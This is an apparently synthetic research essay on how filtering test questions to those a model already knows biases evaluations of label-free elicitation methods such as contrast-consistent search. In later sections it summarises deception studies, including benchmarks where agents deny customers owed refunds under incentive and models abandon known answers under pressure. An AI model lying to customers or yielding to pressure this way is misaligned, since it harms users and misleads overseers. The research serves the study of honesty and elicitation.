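# Selection bias from testing label-free elicitation only on questions a model already knows

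## Label-free elicitation and the reason for filtering its test questions

Label-free elicitation, which most papers call unsupervised elicitation, means getting a language model's best judgement of what is true without using any correct answers. Language models learn to predict text from a very large body of writing, and they pick up popular errors from it along with facts. Researchers want label-free methods for questions so hard that nobody can supply trustworthy answers to train a model on. To test a method, however, they need questions whose answers somebody does know. Some of those questions will be too hard for the model with any method, so an evaluator may keep only the ones the model answers correctly when given correct answers to similar questions. This filter can introduce a selection bias because it changes which questions the score covers.

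Many people believe that body language and facial expressions make liars easy to detect. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a study of dialogues meant to correct false beliefs, lists this claim among misconceptions about cognitive psychology. Because the popular belief is wrong, judging the claim correctly takes some knowledge of research on deception. Suppose an evaluator uses a label-free method to ask a model whether the claim is true, and the model answers yes.

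The case is invented, but experiments have produced the same kind of failure. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and a label for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked for factual correctness, the answers from every method except one kind of ensemble matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

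### Missing knowledge and elicitation failure

The wrong answer about liars could have two causes, and the evaluator sees the same "yes" either way. One is missing knowledge, where the model has no information that would settle the question and no method could do better than guess. The other is elicitation failure, where the model learned the research findings from its training text but the method brought out the popular belief instead.

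Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, make the same point by asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to name Oasis may never have stored the fact. Or it may have stored the fact in a form that lets it say where Oasis first played, but not which band played its first gig there. To separate the two cases, they first checked whether a model could reproduce a fact when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and then whether it could answer differently worded questions about the same fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduced 95–98% of the 2,150 facts when given the passages, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked.

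Developers are very likely to train on Wikipedia, so the first figure is probably too high for specialist questions. Still, the gap appears outside trivia. *Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks in Patent Understanding* (2025) tests whether models can tell very similar patents apart, and attributes their errors mainly to knowledge they had but did not use when they needed it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model ranks the right answer above every wrong candidate but fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

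Calderon and colleagues point out that missing facts call for a larger model or broader training data, while failures of recall call for work on how the model uses what it has already stored. A label-free method is aimed at recall, since it adds no facts to the model.

### Three methods that use no correct answers

The usual way to make a model truthful is to train it on human answers or human ratings. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain why this goes wrong on hard material. A model that imitates people learns to repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings can learn to produce errors that the raters don't notice. On the question about liars, lay annotators would probably give the wrong label themselves. Label-free methods therefore look for another property that distinguishes true answers,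 usually their consistency with one another.

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced, works on the inside of the model and ignores what the model writes. It turns each yes-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations for each, that is, the numbers the network computes while it processes the text. From each "Yes" statement it subtracts the average over all "Yes" statements, and does the same on the "No" side, so that the two no longer differ merely in their last word. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that maps the activations to a probability of being true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two statements, the training minimizes

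(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when the probe commits itself to one side. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 cost 0.01, an undecided 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25, and a contradictory 0.9 and 0.9 cost 1.45. Truth passes this test, but so would any other feature that flips between a statement and its negation, and "most people believe this" is one. Nor does the formula fix which end of the scale means true. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the cost unchanged, and in their evaluation Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

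Internal coherence maximization looks for labels that predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two pairs of contradictory statements. One pair disagrees about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other about whether writing correct code or hacking unit tests is. One statement in each pair must be labelled true and the other false, which leaves four ways to label the set. The algorithm chooses the labelling that favours honesty and correct code, because both fit the model's concept of harmlessness and are therefore the easiest for it to predict from each other. On a real dataset, the algorithm starts from a handful of random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. It repairs any contradiction that a new label causes, always accepts a change that makes the whole set more predictable, and occasionally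 accepts one that does not. The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for the model.

Label-free elicitation is weak when the feature it targets is not salient, meaning prominent in the model's own representation of the questions. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve mentioning the sun, and the method did no better than chance.

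Bootstrapped prompting is the simplest of the three. The model first answers a batch of questions without examples. Those answers, right or wrong, become worked examples in a new prompt, and the model answers again. Its second answers become examples for the next round. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used eight examples in the first such prompt and 128 in the next. The gain comes partly from showing the model what the task is, since even examples with random labels helped on several datasets. On grade-school mathematics, random labels stopped helping early, and getting much further took at least two rounds of the model's own answers. The method is also fast. Labelling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes, whereas internal coherence maximization needed hours for 256. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such techniques may fail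 where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong, as the belief about liars is.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) gives some theoretical basis for the resemblance between the last two methods. It shows that bootstrapping approximately maximizes the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers, and that internal coherence maximization maximizes a variant of this probability. The paper's guarantee of accuracy is only as good as the match between the pretrained model and the process that generates the correct answers. That match may well be poor where the training text repeats a misconception more often than its correction.

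### The supervised reference and the performance gap recovered

An accuracy of, say, 81% is hard to interpret without a comparison, so researchers use a supervised reference, which is the same model on the same task but with correct labels. They call its score the supervised ceiling. Wen and colleagues either fill the prompt with as many correctly labelled examples as fit or fine-tune the model on them. For probes, Burns and colleagues use the labels to train a logistic regression on the same activations that contrast-consistent search uses. Researchers also set a floor, a weak baseline such as the model's answers to a bare prompt.

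The performance gap recovered places a method between the two:

performance gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the bare prompt scores 60%, the supervised reference 90% and the label-free method 81%, the label-free method recovers 21 of the 30 points, or 0.7 of the gap. Based on the averages in the 2022 paper, contrast-consistent search recovered about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and logistic regression.

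The measure comes from work on a related problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a large model on a small model's error-ridden labels, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their floor was the small model's score, and their ceiling was the large model's score when trained on correct labels, which they describe as intuitively "everything the strong model knows". Wen, Qiu and colleagues still use the measure in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where teams of AI agents try to raise it and unsupervised elicitation is one of the baselines to beat.

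The measured ceiling only approximates "everything the strong model knows", because it depends on how many labels the evaluator used. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten more percentage points on two datasets when they used the full training sets instead of the small ones in earlier comparisons. A label-free method that matched the lower ceiling would fall short of the higher one. The floor, which is the model's accuracy with a bare prompt, can also vary. On a task of guessing an author's gender from blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a gap of about 3 points between floor and ceiling, while the earlier paper had found about 15, perhaps partly because of the prompt's format. When the gap is 3 points, a one-point change in accuracy covers about a third of the scale.

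### The filter and the case for it

The papers that introduced these methods report scores over their test sets and print the ceiling alongside. The filter goes a step further and applies the supervised reference to each question separately:

1. Take a set of questions with known correct answers, and hold some of them back as a test set.
2. Give the model the correct labels for the remaining questions, and let this supervised reference answer every test question.
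3. Keep the test questions that it answers correctly and discard the others.
4. Run the label-free method, which sees no labels, and count its right and wrong answers on the kept questions only.

If the reference answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly, the retention rate is 70%. If the label-free method then answers 595 of those 700 correctly, the evaluator reports 85% accuracy. The question about liars is among the 700 if the reference, which is the model given correct labels for similar questions, answers "no". A "yes" from the label-free method then counts as an error. If the reference also answers "yes", the question is dropped and doesn't count against the method.

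This procedure is useful because it measures how well the method brings out answers the model knows. An unfiltered score also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60% of a set of yes-no questions and another knows 90%. With either model, the method brings out 90% of the known answers and guesses at random on questions the model doesn't know. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% with the first model and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% with the second, even though it brings out known answers equally well from both. An evaluator who could keep exactly the questions that each model knows would report 90% for both.

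The performance gap recovered already corrects for part of the effect of the model's ignorance, since ignorance also lowers the ceiling. But it is a ratio of averages, so a developer can't use it to tell which of the method's errors the supervised reference would have avoided. After filtering, the developer can examine each remaining error as one that a better method might have avoided.

The filter also fits the claims made for these methods. Burns, Ye and colleagues state that contrast-consistent search requires activations that hold enough information for a supervised probe to reach high accuracy, if labels were available to train it. The method is not claimed to work where this condition fails, and the filter in effect checks the condition one question at a time.

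Honesty research uses a similar rule. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. It also asks the model each question several times without pressure. If the replies are inconsistent or show no knowledge, it records "no belief" instead of a lie, since a model can't misreport a belief it doesn't hold. However, MASK identifies the model's belief through repeated questioning and needs no correct answers for that step.

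The filter does need correct labels, both to build the supervised reference and to check which test questions the reference got right. But the hard questions on which people mean to use the method come without trustworthy answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the same tension in their weak-to-strong experiments, where they use correct labels for scientific purposes while noting that nobody will have them for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. Canavan and colleagues add that a method's failure on such tasks may go unnoticed until it does serious damage, and give the example of watching for AI systems that break the law in ways no human would spot.

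An evaluator can apply the filter to the question about liars only because psychologists have already settled the answer. The filter can't be applied to a question that nobody has settled. To judge how label-free elicitation would do on such a question, the evaluator can only extrapolate from the filtered score, which covers only questions the model could answer once it had labels.

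## How evaluators decide that a model knows an answer

An evaluator can't directly observe what a model knows, so the filter uses a correct answer as evidence of knowledge. This can lead to two kinds of error. A model with no information about lie detection may still guess the correct answer, "no", to the question about liars, and the filter then keeps a question the model doesn't know. The filter can also wrongly remove the question if a model has learned the research findings but answers "yes" when tested. How often each error happens depends on what the evaluator gives the model before asking and on what counts as a pass.

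### Checks that give the model correct labels

The simplest supervised reference is the model prompted with labelled examples, with its weights unchanged. Small choices in that prompt can lead evaluators to exclude questions the model can answer. For example, many prompts for factual questions let the model reply "unsure", to discourage it from inventing answers. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the tokens (words or word fragments) that the model ranked just below the one it produced. On general-knowledge questions from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B's top-ranked token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, while at least one of its top five did so 57.9% of the time. The second figure probably overstates what the model knows, because three consecutive letters in common counted as a match, so "and" would match "Netherlands". Blocking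 the tokens for "unsure" and letting the model answer anyway gave more convincing evidence. For Llama 3 70B, this raised the share of correct answers about the most popular DBpedia entities from 11.2% to 23.0%. The effect varies a good deal, and Llama 2 70B gained nothing on questions about popular films.

Fine-tuning uses the labels to adjust the model's weights before the evaluator asks the test questions, and it can elicit facts that a prompt does not. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes factual errors in which the correct answer is a possible output but has a low probability. Training that reinforced the model's own rare correct answers made it recall such facts reliably, without adding new facts. This works only for facts that the model already gets right occasionally.

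However, training on labels can also teach a model an answer it never had. For example, Wen and colleagues designed the task with poems about the sun so that no model could know which poem they preferred. An evaluator who fine-tuned a model on labelled pairs could teach it the rule, and it would then answer nearly every test pair correctly. The filter would keep those pairs, and the label-free method's errors on them would count as elicitation failures, although the original model had no knowledge to elicit. Labelled examples in a prompt carry the same risk when the rule is simple enough for the model to learn from them.

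The risk depends on whether the label of one question gives information about the answer to another. Learning who wrote one novel doesn't help a model name the author of the next, but learning that A is married to B also tells it whom B is married to. *Inside-Out* removed overlaps of this kind between its training and test questions. Questions can't be separated as cleanly in tasks that follow a common rule, such as grading or classifying texts. Shrivastava and colleagues got about ten more points out of fine-tuning by using the full training sets, but we can't tell from the ceiling alone whether the extra labels drew out more of what the model already knew or taught it something new.

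An evaluator can also train a probe on labelled pairs of questions and candidate answers, and treat a test question as known if the probe correctly judges its candidate answer. But the probe may learn to detect something other than correctness, and *Inside-Out* describes two ways this can happen. If researchers invent the incorrect answers in the training data, the model will assign most of them a low probability, and the probe may learn to detect improbable text. If the incorrect answers are the model's own mistakes, most of them come from questions that the model doesn't know, and the probe may learn to detect unknown questions instead of wrong answers. To avoid both problems, the study trained its probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. It did not test whether the problems would have arisen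 without these precautions.

### Checks that show the model no labels

The check that takes the least compute is to ask the question once and compare the reply with the known answer. The reply is usually generated by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. *Inside-Out* shows how much the choice of reply matters. It asked each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, and then sampled 1,000 more answers to each question. On average, the greedy answer was correct for 21.2% of the questions, the most common sampled answer for 22.0%, and a randomly chosen sample for 13.3%. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3%. An evaluator would therefore keep between 13% and 44% of the same questions for the same models, depending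 on which of these criteria they used as a filter.

Taking a majority over several samples protects against an unlucky draw, and evaluators can make the test stricter by varying the question. Calderon and colleagues drew eight answers to each of four questions about a fact. Two questions asked for the fact in the direction of the source text, and two asked for it in reverse. They counted a fact as known only if more than half of the gradable answers were correct for all four questions. A model is unlikely to pass this test by luck, but the test excludes a fact if the model fails on even one wording.

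The question format also affects whether a model appears to know an answer. The models in that study had more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. A model could therefore get the question about the Boardwalk club right as multiple choice and wrong as an open question. When the models could reason before answering, they also recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. An evaluator who asks for an immediate answer will discard many of those facts as unknown.

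Deception researchers mostly use a neutrally worded question, one that gives the model no incentive to answer falsely. *The MASK Benchmark* uses three such questions and, for yes-no claims, two indirect ones on the same point. A model's stable view may still be false, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the model has the right answer must compare it with a label.

Using a neutral question to check what a model knows causes a problem when testing label-free elicitation. Asking a plain question is itself a label-free method, and evaluators commonly use it as the baseline. If they keep only the questions that the model answers correctly this way, the baseline accuracy on those questions is 100%, apart from random variation, and no method can improve on it. Deception tests avoid this problem because they add pressure that was absent from the check.

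### Lucky guesses among the kept questions

The number of wrong admissions follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model knows a share k of the questions and answers all of those correctly. On the rest it guesses, and each guess is right with probability g. The filter then keeps a share k + (1 − k)g of all questions. Among the kept questions, the share that the model really knows is

k / (k + (1 − k)g)

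For true/false questions with blind guessing, the chance of a correct guess, g, is 0.5. If the model knows half of 1,000 such questions, the filter keeps the 500 it knows and 250 lucky guesses, so 67% of the kept questions are known. If the model knows only 100, the filter keeps those and 450 lucky guesses, so only 18% are known. Lucky guesses therefore make up the largest share of the kept questions when the questions are hard, where evaluators most want to separate missing knowledge from elicitation failure.

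| Share of questions the model knows | Retention rate with one answer | Known share of kept questions, one answer | Known share of kept questions, three independent answers, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 55% | 18% | 47% |

The evaluator can't observe k, the share of questions the model knows, but can estimate it from the retention rate r and the chance g of guessing correctly: k = (r − g)/(1 − g). A retention rate of 55% on true/false questions suggests that the model knows only about 10% of them. The rest of the retained questions are ones the model guessed correctly. A label-free method has to guess on these too, so they also affect the score that the evaluator reports.

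The estimate is only as accurate as the value used for g, the chance that a model passes without knowing the answer. On misconceptions, g can be close to zero. For example, a model that has learned only the popular belief about liars will answer "yes" every time, so it has almost no chance of passing by luck. If the wording of the statements gives away the answer, g can exceed 0.5.

More possible answers make guessing harder. If a model knows the answers to a tenth of the questions and guesses randomly among four options on the rest, the known share is 31%. A one-in-200 chance of guessing correctly would raise it to 96%. *Inside-Out* picked its four kinds of question partly for this reason, noting that there are about 200 capital cities to guess from but billions of possible spouses. But many tests of label-free methods use yes-no questions, and contrast-consistent search is built around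 them.

Asking each question more than once can filter out lucky guesses. If the model guesses independently each time, it gets three true/false answers right with probability 1/8. When the model knows half of 1,000 questions, requiring three correct answers keeps the 500 it knows and about 62 it guessed, so it knows 89% of the questions kept, as the table shows. Requiring only two correct answers out of three would not help, because a guessing model would still pass half the time, as it does when asked once. A majority rule filters out more guesses than asking once only when each guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

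The 89% also assumes that the samples are independent, but samples from one model are not, because they come from the same weights and prompt. If the model leans towards "true" on a statement it knows nothing about, most of its samples will be "true".

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

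Agreement between samples is a poor guide to knowledge when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. AUROC measures the chance that a detector scores a correct answer above a wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, a detector based on agreement reached 0.88 when the errors varied between samples, but only 0.46 when the same error was repeated. A supervised probe fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A filter with the correct labels still removes these wrong answers, but it can't remove correct guesses, which are presumably just as stable. If the model knows half of the original questions and all three samples repeat one guess, the known share of the filtered questions stays at 67%. The real share is probably between 67% and 89%.

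A better approach is to change the question so that a model with a fixed leaning gets one version wrong. For example, a model that says "true" to everything will fail on either a statement or its negation. Asking a second model is not a substitute. Its guesses would be more independent of the first model's, since Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But its correct answers would be little evidence of what the first model knows.

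### Known answers that the filter discards

Wrong exclusions are harder to count, because the evaluator needs evidence of knowledge that doesn't depend on the model giving the right answer. *Inside-Out* looks for such evidence by comparing how well different methods rank candidate answers. Each method scores the candidates for a question. *Inside-Out* then pairs every correct candidate with every incorrect one and measures the model's knowledge of the question, according to that method, as the share of pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher.

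External methods use only the model's token probabilities. The study tested three: the probability of the model writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the model labeling the answer correct when prompted to check it. Internal methods may also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks the answers better than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

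A question about the Volvo B58 shows how far the methods can disagree. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. When the study asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight comparisons. The correct candidate scored higher in three of them when scored by the probability of writing the answer, in five when scored by the model's own check of each answer, and in all eight when scored by a probe on the activations. A filter based on the greedy answer would discard this question as unknown.

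The candidates for each question came from the greedy answer and the 1,000 samples, which a larger model from a different family graded. If the known answer was not among them, the study added it. The internal method, a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, ranked answers better than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

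On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On just 9% of all questions, the probe gave its top rank to a true answer that the model had never produced. The study therefore found no sign of full knowledge on most of the questions where sampling failed completely, and missing knowledge remains the simplest explanation for those. A filter that discards every question without a correct sample is probably right more often than not, but it also discards the 9%, which is large next to the 21% of questions that filtering by the greedy answer would keep.

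Evaluators probably exclude yes-no questions wrongly less often than these open ones. Having the model judge a given answer was the best external method in every setting, well ahead of measuring its probability of writing that answer, and this is largely why Llama's gap was so small. A model that can't produce a manufacturer's name may still recognise it. Filters therefore tend to admit too many yes-no questions and exclude too many open ones.

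Whether a question that only a probe can answer counts as "known" depends on the method being tested. Contrast-consistent search reads activations and might find such an answer, so a filter based on written answers would remove some questions that it could get right. Bootstrapped prompting depends on what the model writes, so a filter based on a probe would test it on questions whose answers the model may be unable to express. The comparison is fairest when the filter and the method have the same access to the model. Evaluators can get more direct evidence of knowledge from censored models, which have been trained to withhold facts they know.

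### Two knowledge checks from research on deception

Two deception studies from 2026 report how well their knowledge checks performed.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer-service agent whose employer would profit from denying customers what they are owed. It has 112 cases, on matters such as refunds, deposits and insurance claims. The customer is entitled to the remedy in 64 of them, and the other 48 are calibration cases in which the agent would be right to refuse. Before each conversation, with no customer present and nothing at stake, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and must say whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. A conversation counts towards the deception score only if the customer is owed the remedy and the model answered this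 question correctly.

Pass rates were high for the 16 models with reported rates, ranging from 89.2% to 100% on the owed cases and from 87.3% to 97.9% on the calibration cases. The calibration cases are important because a model that always answered "entitled" would pass every owed case without reading it, but would fail every calibration case. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 100% of the owed cases and 87.5% of the calibration cases, so it may lean slightly towards "entitled", and a few of its passes on owed cases may reflect that. An evaluator who filters true/false questions can make the same comparison by reporting separate retention rates for the true and the false statements.

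We can infer little from these rates about questions that a model must answer from memory. The policy and the record are in the prompt, so the check tests whether the model can read them and apply a rule. Even this can be hard for a small model. In the benchmark's training experiments, versions of Llama 3.1 8B passed only 67–73% of the checks. If a model passes 70% of yes-no checks and guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, it knows the answer in 40% of cases, and only 57% of its passes reflect knowledge.

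The check also covers only the entitlement itself. If an agent admits the entitlement but invents a fee or a deadline, it has lied about something the check doesn't test. In 32.8% of the conversations with a lie under incentive alone, the agent mentioned the owed remedy at some point. The benchmark therefore relies on a separate control without the conflicting incentive, in which no reported model had a deception rate above 2.1%.

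*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) uses questions, mostly trivia, that a model answers correctly more than half the time when asked neutrally but wrongly under pressure. Most of the pressure comes from a system prompt that demands agreement with a user's mistaken belief.

They later repeated the majority test on the held-out questions, all of which had passed as known, by drawing three fresh neutral answers to each. The majority was correct again for 70.3% of 286 questions with QwQ-32B, but for only 46.7% of 120 questions with a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At least one of the three answers was correct for 84.6% and 70.0% of the questions, respectively.

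These figures are probably worse than an ordinary filter would produce, because the questions were all ones on which the model gave in under pressure, and a model may give in more readily where its knowledge is shaky. The scoring may have lowered them slightly more, because a reply that ran out of space before reaching an answer did not count as correct. Even so, any such check is somewhat unstable. A model that gets a question right half the time will pass a majority-of-three test half the time, so a question that passed once may fail the next day even if the model has not changed.

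Tang and Khanna respond by judging what a model believes from its neutral answers in the same run as the test, instead of trusting the original admission. They also take those answers from the version of the model under test. When they used the original model's neutral answers to judge versions they had retrained, 33 of 345 verdicts changed. The same caution applies to a supervised reference made by fine-tuning, because its weights differ from those of the model the label-free method works on.

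## Which questions the filter keeps

A question is more likely to pass the filter if it is easy, familiar or well represented. An easy question has clear wording and takes few steps to answer. A familiar one is about a fact that the training text states often. A question is well represented if the difference between true and false is prominent in the model's activations. These properties often occur together, but a label-free method depends most directly on the last one.

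### Difficulty

A model has more chances to go wrong on a question that takes several steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers 90% of one-step questions correctly but only 59% of five-step questions. From equal numbers of each, the filter would keep about three one-step questions for every two five-step ones. Real errors are rarely independent, and a model that reasons at length can catch some of them, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

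A question's difficulty also depends on whether it asks for a fact in the direction of the source text or in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 for facts it had stored, without letting it reason first, it recalled 82.9% in the source direction and 74% in reverse. Both questions are about the same fact, so the difference can't come from how often the training text mentions it. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2, so a filter that allows reasoning is less biased against reversed questions.

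There is less evidence that clear wording matters. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded much like Wikipedia with natural paraphrases, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. But they had already removed every question that was ambiguous or had more than one answer. A vague question could still fail the filter because the model's answer and the answer key are based on different readings of it.

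### Familiarity

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that named both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000. Each prompt included four other questions with their correct answers, so a filter with a very small supervised reference would have kept roughly these percentages of the questions.

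To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions for which they had removed many documents. They also checked whether questions about rare facts were harder in themselves. On a second set of questions, human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. An unfamiliar question can therefore be easy for anyone who has the source.

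*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each subject was. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with six billion parameters answered 15% correctly and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. The study also found that models could guess some kinds of fact, for example by answering "red" when asked for a colour. Some unfamiliar questions will therefore pass the filter because the model guessed correctly.

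Page views are an imperfect measure, because a famous person's biography also contains obscure facts. *LMEnt* (2025) found that accuracy on PopQA correlated more strongly with the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer than with popularity. Most recent studies still use popularity, since the training data of the leading models is not public.

The effect is large in small models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 factual questions, grouped by the page views of their subjects. The model answered 5% correctly in the least-viewed group and 52% in the most-viewed group. If an evaluator took equal numbers of questions from these two groups and kept only those the model answered correctly, 91% of the kept questions would come from the most-viewed group.

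Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Gemini 3 Pro. The model had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Multiplying the two rates gives overall recall rates of about 84% and 60%. Popular facts would therefore make up 58% of the kept questions if the evaluator started with equal numbers of each, or about 55% if the model could also reason first. The two studies used different questions and different definitions of popularity, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 91% and 58%. Stronger models probably reduce the bias towards familiar facts, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

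Recall can still depend on how popular a subject is. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 200 subjects from each of three popularity levels and measured recall, the share of the reference facts that a model produced. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.34 at the two lower levels and 0.47 at the highest, while Llama 4 Scout had a recall of about 0.09 at all three. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), likewise concludes that scaling has improved average performance but failures persist on rare and specialist knowledge.

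### How prominent truth is in the activations

A model may have the information needed to answer a question while its activations mainly reflect something else. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that label-free methods then find the other feature. They first proved that a probe can minimize the loss of contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The probe that training finds therefore depends on which property is easiest to read from the activations.

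In one of their experiments, the task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. The ordinary prompt contained the review and ended with "positive" in one copy and "negative" in the other. The altered prompt first introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave her opinion, positive or negative, after the review. The experimenters assigned her opinion at random, so it gave no information about the review.

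They ran both versions through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and recorded the activations at layer 30 of 80. They then trained probes with three label-free methods: contrast-consistent search, a method that uses the direction in which the activations vary most, and a clustering algorithm. They repeated each training run from 50 random starting points to rule out luck.

With the ordinary prompt, all three methods classified the reviews well. With the altered prompt, their probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A plot showed that this was because the activations fell into two large groups according to Alice's opinion, with a smaller separation between positive and negative reviews within each group. Chinchilla still represented the correct answer, but less prominently than the opinion. Replacing Alice's opinion with a random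 word, either "Banana" or "Shed", also reduced accuracy on the reviews to chance.

A version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions was harder to distract, and gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word attributed to Alice, rather than an opinion. In either case, the probes did not find the answer to the question. Canavan and colleagues later found the same weakness in newer methods.

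A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout these experiments. If an evaluator had used it as the supervised reference, most of the altered reviews would have passed the filter, and the label-free methods would have failed on them. So passing the filter makes it more likely that truth is the most prominent feature, but does not guarantee it.

The closest measurement of that tendency is in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). They paired exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and university subjects, with their candidate answers to form true and false statements. They tested how well probes on Llama 3.1 8B could separate the two. The AUROC was consistently higher on the questions the model had answered correctly than on the full set. The difference between kept and discarded questions is probably larger, because the full set includes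 the kept ones.

Haller and colleagues also found that the advantage depends on the original wording. When they added typing errors or rearranged the sentences, the separation weakened about as quickly on the correctly answered questions as on the full set. The model may therefore represent a kept question well in the form the evaluator tested and poorly in another.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) provides some evidence for a method that uses almost no labels. Vicidomini gave a small Qwen model pairs of statements that differed in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the direction along which the activations in each pair differed most. Labels only determined which end of that direction meant true. However, someone who knew the facts had to write the pairs, so the procedure as a whole was not label-free. Vicidomini also trained an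 ordinary supervised probe for comparison.

| Statements | AUROC, direction found without labels | AUROC, supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts that the model could state | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, where the model could state about a third of the facts | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Both approaches did better on the facts the model knew. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the direction reached only about 0.66. The common facts also differ from the others in subject matter, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the model's knowledge.

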